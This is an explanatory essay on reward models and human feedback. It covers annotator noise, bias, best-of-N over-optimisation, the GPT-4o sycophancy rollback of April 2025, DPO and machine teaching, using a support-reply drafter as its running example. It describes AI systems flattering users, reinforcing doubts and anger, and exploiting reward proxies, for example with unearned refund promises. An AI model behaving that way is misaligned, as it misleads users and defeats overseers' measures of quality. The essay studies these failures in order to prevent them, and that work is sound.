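In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where nobody had a strong preference. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the replies in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste or ambiguous requests.

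This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the annotators again. A person who repeats only 68% of their choices would disagree with an exact copy of themselves on 32% of pairs. Random error could explain much of the disagreement that looks like taste, especially on close pairs, but finding out how much would require a repeat test on the same data.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of real disagreement. A person asked when Malaysia became independent may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Training a model on only the winning answer would teach it to give that answer and drop the other.

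They also asked 20 Malaysians to mark replies to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three replies, judged by three people. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the replies. But people accepted replies 65% of the time, and accepting them at random at that rate would have given the same result for about 80% of prompts. The count shows that choosing one winner discards replies that people find acceptable, but it is not evidence that different groups hold different views. The written justifications are better support for that claim.

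Some disagreement comes from the question itself. When annotators for *Safe RLHF* (2023) judged helpfulness and safety together, they agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged each separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. An agent comparing drafts may likewise need to ask about accuracy and tone separately.

### What a proxy does with random error

A reward model can pool answers from similar pairs, so it doesn't need several votes on every pair. Suppose 88% of careful agents would prefer draft A, but agents click the wrong draft 20% of the time. Draft A then receives 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 73% of the votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the drafts' scores shrinks from 2 points to 1, but A still scores higher. With enough answers, random error narrows the gaps between scores without changing their order.

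Averaging people's ratings can make a model look more reliable than the people it imitates. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 AI replies, with about five people rating each reply. One person's ratings matched the average of the others with an alpha of 0.320, while an AI judge matched the human average with an alpha of 0.583. Part of the difference could be that a single person's ratings contain more random error, though the judge may also have understood the task better.

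To test the effect of random error, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on fresh pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average gap between the scores for better and worse replies shrank much faster. It halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. A developer who watches only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

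That loss matters when the scores are used to select outputs. Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 replies, then scored the picks with the model trained on unswapped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Even at 50%, the corrupted model's score for its chosen reply kept rising as the number of replies grew.

When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal was nearly destroyed. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Wu takes this as a warning, since people are least consistent on close pairs. But reversing every answer in a group is harsher than ordinary inconsistency and closer to a systematic error, because a person who can't decide gives roughly random answers.

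### What it does with bias

A reward model learns biases in human answers as if they were preferences. If staff are biased towards longer drafts, the model learns to score longer drafts higher. Yet most methods for learning from people assume that their answers are noisy but unbiased, as Lindner and El-Assady (2022) point out in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*.

Training can then exaggerate the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that training increases sycophancy when agreeable replies are over-represented among the original policy's high-scoring replies. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply scores g points more than every correcting one, and the share of agreeing replies changes as follows:

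```
new share = s × exp(βg) / (s × exp(βg) + 1 − s)
```

Here s is the share before training and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the agreeing reply, so g is 1, and the original policy agrees with false claims 40% of the time. The share rises to 64% when β is 1 and to 93% when β is 3. If the original policy never agreed with false claims, the share would stay at zero. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

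Direct use has the same weakness, because the biased answers themselves become the reward.

### What it does with disagreement

A standard reward model gives each reply one score, so it can fail to distinguish a pair that firmly divides people from a pair where nobody prefers either reply. Both should get a score gap near zero, but Zhang and colleagues found that the gap in disputed pairs was about as large as in pairs where people agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's answer. In pairs that most annotators had called ties, one large public model gave the higher-scored reply an average 76% chance of being preferred.

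Conflicting answers can also teach a model to rely on irrelevant cues. When Liu and colleagues mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, their reward models tended to pick up features such as text format.

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each reply, so that a wide range signals likely disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that such models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly predicts an average and a spread. Somebody still has to decide what the reply drafter should do when the range is wide. It could ask the customer a question or follow the individual agent's taste.

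The score also depends on whose answers went into it. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) note in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* that about 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data. A reward model can predict those 20 people's answers very well but predict other people's poorly.

### An early comparison with error-free labels

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared crowds with an error-free labeller. They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, using reward models that learned from 1,000 labelled pairs of clips for each task. They labelled each pair with either the majority choice of 50 people or the choice of a hand-written formula that scored the movement.

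Human labels and formula labels produced similar policies for most of the labelling period. After the first round, when the same clips had received both kinds of label, the human labels gave better results on all three tasks. After the last round, the formula labels gave better results. On a scale where 1 matches a policy trained directly on the formula, the late averages for human and formula labels were 0.61 and 0.96 for standing, 0.80 and 0.91 for walking, and 0.53 and 0.60 for running.

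Random error probably doesn't explain the late gap, since a majority of 50 should remove most of it. The people were also agreeing more by then, with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters, up from about 0.1 to 0.45. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggled to guide the figure once its movements were nearly right. The figure that learned to "walk" from human answers was actually running, with both feet off the ground. The comparison also favours the formula, because the researchers used it both to label the clips and to measure the results.

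They also tried training only on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement. For walking, this scored 0.56, compared with 0.87 for a random selection and 0.49 for the pairs with the lowest agreement. High-agreement pairs may be too obvious to teach much, so cleaning data by discarding every disputed pair is risky. These labels came from a formula for a simple physical task, so the results are weak evidence about today's AI judges.

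### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model flattered them and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

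The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on replies. OpenAI does not explain how it turned the votes into a reward. Reinforcement learning requires scores for new replies that no user has voted on, so OpenAI probably trained a model to predict the votes.

Before release, the automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company chose the users' positive response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

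OpenAI states all of that as fact but is more cautious about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, may have made the model sycophantic in combination. It believes that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the votes, so nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed.

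OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but a later article in The Decoder, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone did warn that it was sycophantic. The article, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the investigation, describes worrying emails from users in March, a month before the update, so the new reward cannot explain every such case.

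The votes show why agreement among users is weak evidence of quality. Asking the same users again, or asking more of them, would probably have produced more approval. A test with known answers, which counts how often the model agrees with users who are wrong, had a better chance of exposing the problem. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. For the reply drafter, a similar test could use a hundred messages from customers who have misread the refund policy.

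## What a learned proxy adds and what errors it brings

A reward model can score far more drafts than a support team can, and its scores vary less than one person's ratings. To judge how useful this is, a developer can first work out how many human ratings one of the model's scores replaces.

### A break-even rule

Suppose that different people's ratings of the same draft have a standard deviation of s. The proxy's typical error is e, measured against the average rating that a large number of people would give. Averaging n independent ratings leaves an error of about s/√n, which equals e when:

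```
n = s² / e²
```

If s is 1 point and e is 0.5, each proxy score is as accurate as the average of four ratings. It is equivalent to one rating if e is 1, and to a quarter of a rating if e is 2. Matching the accuracy of the proxy with e = 0.5 on a million drafts would take four million human ratings, or about 11,000 hours at 10 seconds each.

To estimate e, the developer can ask k people to rate each of a few hundred drafts that the proxy has not been trained on. The average squared gap between the proxy's score and the people's average also includes the people's own error, so the developer has to subtract that:

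```
e² = average squared gap − s²/k
```

With five raters per draft, s = 1 and an average squared gap of 0.45, e² is 0.25. With one rater per draft, the same proxy would show an average squared gap of 1.25. A developer who forgot to subtract the rater noise would conclude that the proxy was less accurate than a single rater.

The rule treats the average rater's judgment as correct, so a proxy that has learned a bias the raters share can still have a small e.

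### Errors that repeat

The rule applies to one draft at a time, but training combines the scores of thousands. Suppose some drafts open with a long apology that adds nothing, and the proxy overrates all of them by 0.5 points. If people rate 10,000 such drafts once each, their random errors nearly cancel, and the average is off by about 0.01 points. The proxy's average over the same drafts is still 0.5 points too high, so its 10,000 scores show whether apologies help no more reliably than four human ratings would.

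Most proxies make a mixture of errors, some peculiar to one draft and some shared by every draft of a certain kind. If b is the shared part, then over n drafts of that kind the squared errors are:

```
people, one rating per draft:  s²/n
proxy:                         b² + (e² − b²)/n
```

These are equal when n = (s² − e² + b²)/b². With s = 1, e = 0.5 and b = 0.2, that is about 20 drafts, and beyond that number the human ratings are the better guide. With b = 0.1, it is 76. In a long training run, b therefore matters more than e. The developer can estimate b by sorting the test drafts into groups, such as long drafts or drafts that offer a discount, and averaging the proxy's signed error within each group. This method misses errors that nobody thought to look for.

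Better labels don't necessarily remove shared errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model can generalise wrongly even when every label is correct, because many scoring rules fit the same data. If the top-rated replies in the training set all opened with an apology, the data can't show whether people liked the apology or the rest of the reply.

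### A best-of-N example

Training also leads the policy to make the mistakes that the proxy scores too highly more often. The simplest example is best-of-N selection, where the policy writes N drafts and the proxy picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose the real quality of most drafts follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy scores these drafts perfectly. One draft in 100 promises a refund the customer isn't owed. Its real quality is −2, but the proxy gives it a 4 because customers in the training data liked generous replies. The last column shows the results if one person rates each draft instead, with a random error of 1 point and no bias toward false promises.

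| Drafts (N) | Chance that one is a false promise | Proxy's score for its pick | Real quality of proxy's pick | Real quality of person's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 92% | 3.9 | −1.6 | 2.0 |

The proxy's score rises all the way down the table, but real quality peaks at around 16 drafts and then falls sharply, which is over-optimisation. The break-even rule doesn't predict this. The proxy's typical error is only 0.6 points, so by that rule each of its scores is worth almost three ratings, and the proxy does choose better than the person when N is small.

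The damage comes from rare, large errors. If the proxy's errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated to quality, picking from more drafts would keep improving the result, though quality would rise less than the proxy's scores. In reinforcement learning, the same problem develops more gradually, as drafts with false promises grow from 1% of the total to a larger share.

### How hard to push a proxy

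In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect using a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against them. The gold score first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The curves changed smoothly with proxy size, so the peak was predictable.

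A proxy trained on more answers should withstand more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for how much more:

```
gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(p × M)))
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of real quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy. p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, so it reflects how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. More optimisation helps while K is below ln(pM). Above that, the comparison data limit further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

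If p were 0.01, 5,000 comparisons would support a divergence of about 3.9, and 50,000 would support 6.2. Ten times the data would raise the achievable gain by only 26%. For best-of-N with a large N, the divergence is about ln N − 1, so the developer can increase N roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The formula's constants are less certain than its shape because the derivation assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent and normally distributed. A developer can use the formula to decide how much further to optimize against the proxy after collecting more data, but needs to find the starting point by experiment.

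A theorem rules out a perfectly safe proxy in most cases. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy unhackable if it never ranks one policy above another when the real reward ranks the second higher. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the real reward does or ranks them all equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains that for a finite set of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy nearly always exists. Choosing among five finished versions of the reply drafter is therefore safer in principle than training one, although the finite-set result doesn't provide the safe proxy.

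A proxy can track the real reward on the starting policy's behaviour, then lose that correlation during training and leave the policy worse than it began. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes this failure and, to prevent it, proposes a version of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### An early test with 800 translations

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared a learned proxy with direct use of the same human ratings. They started with a German-to-English translation system trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text and tried to improve its translations of TED talks.

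Sixteen university students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 students compared the same translations in pairs. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Adjusting for each rater's generosity raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28, and keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51.

The researchers then trained one version of the system directly on the ratings of the 800 logged translations. For the proxy version, they trained a reward estimator to predict the ratings, and the system learned from the estimator's scores for new translations. They repeated both with automatic scores in place of the ratings, calculated by comparing each translation with a correct one. The results are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

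| Source of the reward | Translations rewarded | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting system) | None | 27.0 |
| Human ratings, used directly | 800 logged | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on human comparisons | New ones | 27.8 |
| Estimator trained on human ratings | New ones | 28.1 |
| Automatic scores, used directly | 800 logged | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on automatic scores | New ones | 28.2 |
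| Automatic scores, unlimited | New ones | 32.5 |

The estimator gained 1.1 points over the starting system, about twice as much as direct use. But the direct version also lacked exploration. It could only make the 800 logged translations more or less likely, while the proxy version sampled five new translations of each sentence and learned from their scores. Direct use can include exploration, as it does in Cursor Tab, where users react to fresh suggestions from each new version.

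The estimator also had the advantage of extra data. To stop it from memorising 800 examples, the researchers also trained it on 90,000 automatically scored translations of general text, which made up about four-fifths of its training examples. The 0.6-point gap between 27.5 and 28.1 therefore combines the effects of the proxy, the exploration and the extra data. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed people to rate new translations throughout training.

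Errors in the human ratings made little difference. Clean automatic scores gave the same result as human ratings when used directly, and only 0.1 points more when used through an estimator. The shortage of ratings was the greater problem. With an accurate score for every new translation, the system reached 32.5, but those scores required correct translations of the whole training set, and anyone who has those can train on them directly. The estimator still helped, even though its correlation with a standard measure of translation quality was only about 0.22.

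Logs from live products usually contain human feedback only on the output the system considered best, because companies don't show users the alternatives. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, describe a way to combine logged human ratings with a proxy's scores. The proxy scores new outputs, and for each logged output, training also uses the difference between the human rating and the proxy's score. If the proxy gives a logged draft 0.9 and a person gave it 0.4, the correction is −0.5. These corrections can offset the proxy's errors on outputs that people have rated. They noted that nobody had yet measured whether the bias a proxy introduces outweighs the noise it removes.

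### When the ratings are worthless

A proxy can't recover information that the ratings never contained. Before the 800-translation experiment, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues tried to learn from 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to 69,412 translated product titles (*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, 2018). Half the titles had five stars. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their averages did not correlate with the users' averages (−0.05). Users may have been rating the product, the photograph or their purchase rather than the translation.

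A reward estimator trained on star ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the ratings it was supposed to predict. The same kind of estimator reached 0.88 when trained on automatic scores, so its design was probably not the cause. The star ratings did not significantly improve translation.

A reward based on shoppers' clicks did work. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers scored the title by the share of its words that also appeared in the search. Shoppers have a reason to care whether the results they click on match, and nobody had to judge the translation. Before training a proxy, a developer should check a few hundred answers against careful expert ratings. If the two are unrelated, asking a better question will help more than improving the model.

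### Twenty thousand choices instead of 200,000

Google DeepMind's Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, provide more recent evidence for using a proxy. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on choices between pairs of responses, updating both the model and its reward model after every 64 choices. One round works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and a simulated person chooses between two of the 16.
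2. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
3. The reward model picks the best and worst of the 16 responses to each prompt. It also picks two such pairs for each of 64 new prompts, which the simulated person never sees.
4. The policy learns from all these pairs.

The policy learns from about 256 pairs per round, but only 64 of them are labeled with a choice. Even for those 64, the reward comes from the reward model's predicted probability. If the model gives a response a 55% chance of being preferred, the response earns a reward of 0.05, plus a small constant that keeps training stable. Using the choices directly would count a narrow win and a clear win the same.

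The best version, which also selected the pairs to ask about, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a conventional method that used 200,000. Both methods had a reward model, so the saving comes from fresher feedback and better-chosen pairs, not from having a proxy. The conventional method collected all its choices at the start, on responses from the original policy.

The evidence for the proxy comes from a separate comparison in which Asghari and colleagues updated the policy without a reward model. The best version without one did somewhat better than the conventional method, but was not competitive with the version that had a reward model and continuous updates. They give few details of the alternatives they tried, so a better method without a reward model may exist.

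The simulated person's choices are also easier for a proxy to learn than real people's would be. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro scored both responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula converted the scores into the probability of choosing each one. The learner's reward model assumes the same formula, so its errors came from limited data and model size, not from human biases such as preferring the response on the left. The simulator also judged the final results, so the win rates couldn't show any failing that its scores miss.

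The paper also projects a 1,000-fold reduction in the number of choices needed, with a million matching a billion under the conventional method. This projection extrapolates from curves fitted to runs of up to 200,000 choices, and it extends the conventional method's curve to 5,000 times the largest run.

### TAMER and COACH

Earlier researchers faced the same choice when they trained robots with praise and criticism. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, uses a learned proxy. It trains a model to predict the feedback a person would give to each action, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. COACH uses feedback directly. If a person responds to an action with f, such as +1 or −1, COACH changes the policy as follows:

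```
change in parameters = learning rate × f × gradient of ln(probability of the action)
```

Praise makes an action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) explains that this is a standard reinforcement learning update with the human feedback, f, in place of the advantage. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the actions the current policy takes. If an action is worth 5, its advantage is +2 while the policy averages 3, and −2 once the policy's average rises to 7.

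MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), who designed COACH, tested whether people give feedback in this relative way in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal. Each worker saw a dog behave badly, passably or well in the first two rounds, then passably in the third. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of the third round an average of +9.8 if their dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been passable, and −10.8 if it had been good.

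This causes trouble for a proxy that treats feedback as a fixed score. In a test on a small wheeled robot, COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three and tended to forget earlier lessons. The trainer once taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, which TAMER added together. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying, the robot drove off. That reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER's predicted reward for staying fell below its prediction for moving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

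The robot test is weak evidence on its own, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors and used training strategies that COACH was designed for. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods in a simulated grid with three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well when the feedback showed whether each action was correct, but badly when the feedback was the immediate reward, because it never considers later rewards. The original COACH can also settle on a poor policy, because it ignores how much less distant rewards should count. Both methods can fail when people's feedback means something different from what the algorithm assumes.

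A support agent's standards can shift in the same way. An agent used to terrible drafts may approve a mediocre one in January, then reject a similar one in June after the drafter has improved. A reward model trained on both answers gets contradictory targets. Comparisons between drafts reduce this problem, which is the advantage Christiano saw in them.

### Where DPO fits

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) can do without a reward model because it treats the policy's own probabilities as scores:

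```
score of a draft = β × ln(its probability now / its probability at the start)
```

The constant β sets how strongly the method penalizes moving away from the starting model. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to maximize the resulting probability of people's choices. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred draft and halved that of the rejected one. The gap in scores is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.14, so the policy implies a 53% chance that a person would choose the preferred draft, and DPO would keep widening the gap.

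DPO counts as direct use of human feedback. In its standard form it learns only from drafts that people have compared, so, like the direct version in the translation experiment, it doesn't explore other drafts.

Removing the reward model saves a step, but it also fails to prevent over-optimisation. The scores are still a fitted guess at what people want, so the policy can still learn to write long apologies because they score well. Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall in quality with methods that omit the reward model.

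### When cheaper feedback provably helps

A proxy may also learn from the wrong people. A company might have plenty of choices by junior staff and only a few by experienced agents. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, prove that the cheaper data reduce the number of expert answers needed if four conditions hold:

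1. The expert and the proxy group requests in the same way. If the expert would treat two requests alike, so would the proxy, and the reverse.
2. Every kind of response that the expert gives is one that the proxy gives to some request, even if it is the wrong request.
3. A small number of dimensions is enough to describe the proxy's responses.
4. If the proxy responds to two requests in similar ways, the expert's responses to them are not wildly different.

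Zhu and colleagues give the example of a student doctor and an experienced one who both recognise that two patients have the same complaint, a recurring morning headache. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a test. The student makes the same mistake with both patients, so a small correction fixes both. Zhu and colleagues would not expect crowdworkers without medical training to recognise the shared complaint, because they might not notice that the time of day matters.

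The policy first learns from the plentiful proxy data. A small added component, called an adapter, then learns from the expert's answers how to convert the proxy's response into the expert's. With the proxy data, the number of expert answers needed depends on the much smaller number in the third condition instead of the number of dimensions required to describe a request, which can be very large. This can make a huge difference because the number of answers needed grows exponentially with the dimension. If it grew as 10 to the power of the dimension, going from ten dimensions to three would reduce it from 10 billion to 1,000.

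Some expert answers are always needed, because even unlimited data from the student can only produce a perfect copy of the student. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy that fails one of them may still help.

For the reply drafter, the first condition is the easiest to check. If junior staff give the same reply to "cancel my order" and "cancel my subscription" but senior staff don't, no adapter can recover the difference, because the first stage has already merged the two requests. The developer could ask both groups to sort 100 messages by the kind of reply they need, then look for messages that junior staff group together and senior staff separate.

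### Stopping to collect fresh feedback

If over-optimisation is likely at some point, the developer can watch for it and then repair the proxy. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this approach on two tasks that have no automatic test of quality. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments. A stronger Claude model played the human expert, and a copy of the model in training served as the proxy. The basic loop has four steps:

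1. Train against the proxy for 50 steps.
2. Ask the expert to grade about 100 new outputs.
3. If the expert's average grade has not clearly fallen, carry on training.
4. If it has, collect fresh written feedback on the policy's current outputs, update the proxy and resume.

For comparison, training directly on the expert's scores took around 100,000 gradings and raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each proxy recovered.

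| Proxy | Task | Improvement recovered | Reduction in expert gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | Stories | 8% | Not reported |
| Never updated | Research plans | 39% | Not reported |
| New instructions based on feedback | Stories | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| New instructions based on feedback | Research plans | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Retrained on feedback | Stories | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
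| Retrained on more feedback | Stories | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Retrained on feedback | Research plans | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the proxy's instructions took little effort but had limited benefit, and on research plans it did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Retraining the proxy worked much better. At 7 minutes per grading, the time CH-Wang's annotators took to compare two long answers, 100,000 gradings would take about 11,700 hours. A tenfold reduction would save more than 10,000 hours, though people would need extra time to write their feedback.

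The written feedback was essential. When Ye and Benton retrained the story proxy on the expert's scores alone, with the same number of gradings as the version that recovered 100%, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. Unlike a score, a written explanation gives the proxy reasons that may still apply after the policy's style has changed.

The experiments support fresh feedback more strongly than the stopping rule. The retrained proxies were robust enough that the researchers updated them at fixed intervals, without waiting for the expert's grades to fall. They used the stopping check with the weaker proxies, where it used up much of the expert budget. They ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model. Its grades for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100, so the experiments included some noise, but not the fatigue or week-long delays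 that can come with human feedback.

Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so stopping early still matters when the proxy is weak. The developer needs enough staff ratings at each check to notice a fall in time. Suppose ratings of different drafts have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 ratings before and 100 after, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14, so the developer can reliably notice only a fall of about 0.3 points or more. Noticing a fall of 0.1 would take about 800 ratings each time. The developer can add those ratings to the proxy's training data, so the money spent on checking also pays for the next update.

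## Whether the user or the system should choose the examples

Suppose a support team agrees to rate 800 drafts. The developer can draw them at random from everything the policy has written, let the system choose which ones to ask about, or use examples that staff notice or write themselves. This choice can change the number of ratings a system needs by a factor of 100 or more.

### Finding a cut-off among 1,000 requests

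Suppose the reply drafter has to learn when to pass a refund request to a manager. The developer has 1,000 past requests, sorted by amount. The team passes on every request above a certain amount, but nobody has written that amount down, so the system has to work it out from requests that staff label "handle" or "pass on".

If staff label requests chosen at random, the system learns only that the cut-off lies between the largest request labelled "handle" and the smallest labelled "pass on". The cut-off could be in any of 1,001 places, counting both ends of the list. If all of them are equally likely, 10 labels leave about 166 possible places on average, 100 leave 19, and 500 leave 3. The system can identify the exact cut-off only if staff have labelled the requests immediately on both sides of it. For an even chance of that, they would need to label about 700 requests.

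With queries, the system uses binary search. It asks about the request in the middle of the list, and the answer rules out half the possibilities. It then asks about the middle of what remains. Ten questions are enough, because they can separate 1,024 possibilities (2 to the power of 10).

A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, the largest request to handle and the smallest to pass on. Two would still be enough for a million requests, while binary search would need 20 questions. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) introduces its subject with a version of this case and the same rough figures of 1,000, 10 and 2.

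### What the teacher has to know

The two examples work only if the teacher knows all of the following:

- where the cut-off is
- that the system is looking for a single cut-off in the refund amount, and not for a pattern in the customer's wording
- where to find a request just above the cut-off and one just below it
- how the system turns examples into a rule

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a system has to learn the number θ in the formula y = θx, using ridge regression, a common method that pulls estimates towards zero. From one example, it calculates:

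```
estimate of θ = xy / (x² + λ)
```

The constant λ sets the strength of the pull. If θ is 2 and λ is 1, the correct example (x = 1, y = 2) gives an estimate of 1. To teach the system that θ is 2, the teacher has to show it the false example (x = 1, y = 4). Support staff can't make such adjustments for a language model, because they don't know how it will generalise from an example.

A teacher who can state the cut-off can enter it directly. Teaching by example is more useful when the teacher can judge each case but can't state the rule. Such a teacher may not know which two cases lie just on either side of the cut-off.

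Binary search has a different weakness, which is its sensitivity to wrong labels. The textbook comparison, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) repeats, assumes that every label is correct. A mistake on the first question sends the search into the wrong half of the list, though mistakes on the last few questions matter less because the search is already close to the cut-off. If staff make independent mistakes on 10% of their answers, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Putting each question to five people and taking the majority raises the chance to 92%, but takes 50 answers.

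### How people choose examples

People who choose their own teaching examples rarely start with ones near the decision boundary. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant arranged photographs along a ruler from least to most graspable, labelled them, and then showed the robot as few as they thought necessary, about eight on average. Twenty started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and nobody with one near their cut-off. Most said they had wanted to begin with clear examples. The robot did not actually learn from the examples, so participants had no signs of progress to guide them.

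Clear examples can be better if the learner hasn't been told which feature matters. A melon and a small stool may be almost equally graspable, but they differ in colour, shape and material, and any of those could explain why only one is labelled "graspable". Khan and colleagues analysed a learner that picks at random among all the single-feature cut-offs that fit two examples. With no irrelevant features, their formula gives an error of almost zero for a pair right at the cut-off and 25% for a pair at the extremes. With ten irrelevant features, the error is 50% for the pair at the cut-off, the same as guessing, and 44% for the extremes. Two examples at the cut-off are therefore best for a system that is already set up to look at the refund amount.

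People have more trouble choosing negative examples. In Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, 24 people taught a robot that a "house" is a pink triangle on top of a square. The pieces also varied in size, and the square could be any colour. Five examples are enough:

1. Show a house.
2. Show another house with every irrelevant property changed.
3. Show three objects that aren't houses, each wrong in just one of the three properties that matter.

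Only six people taught the concept completely, and they used about 11 examples on average. Most of the positive examples were useful, but only about a third of the negative ones were as informative as possible. The other negative examples either added nothing new or changed several properties at once, so it was unclear which property mattered.

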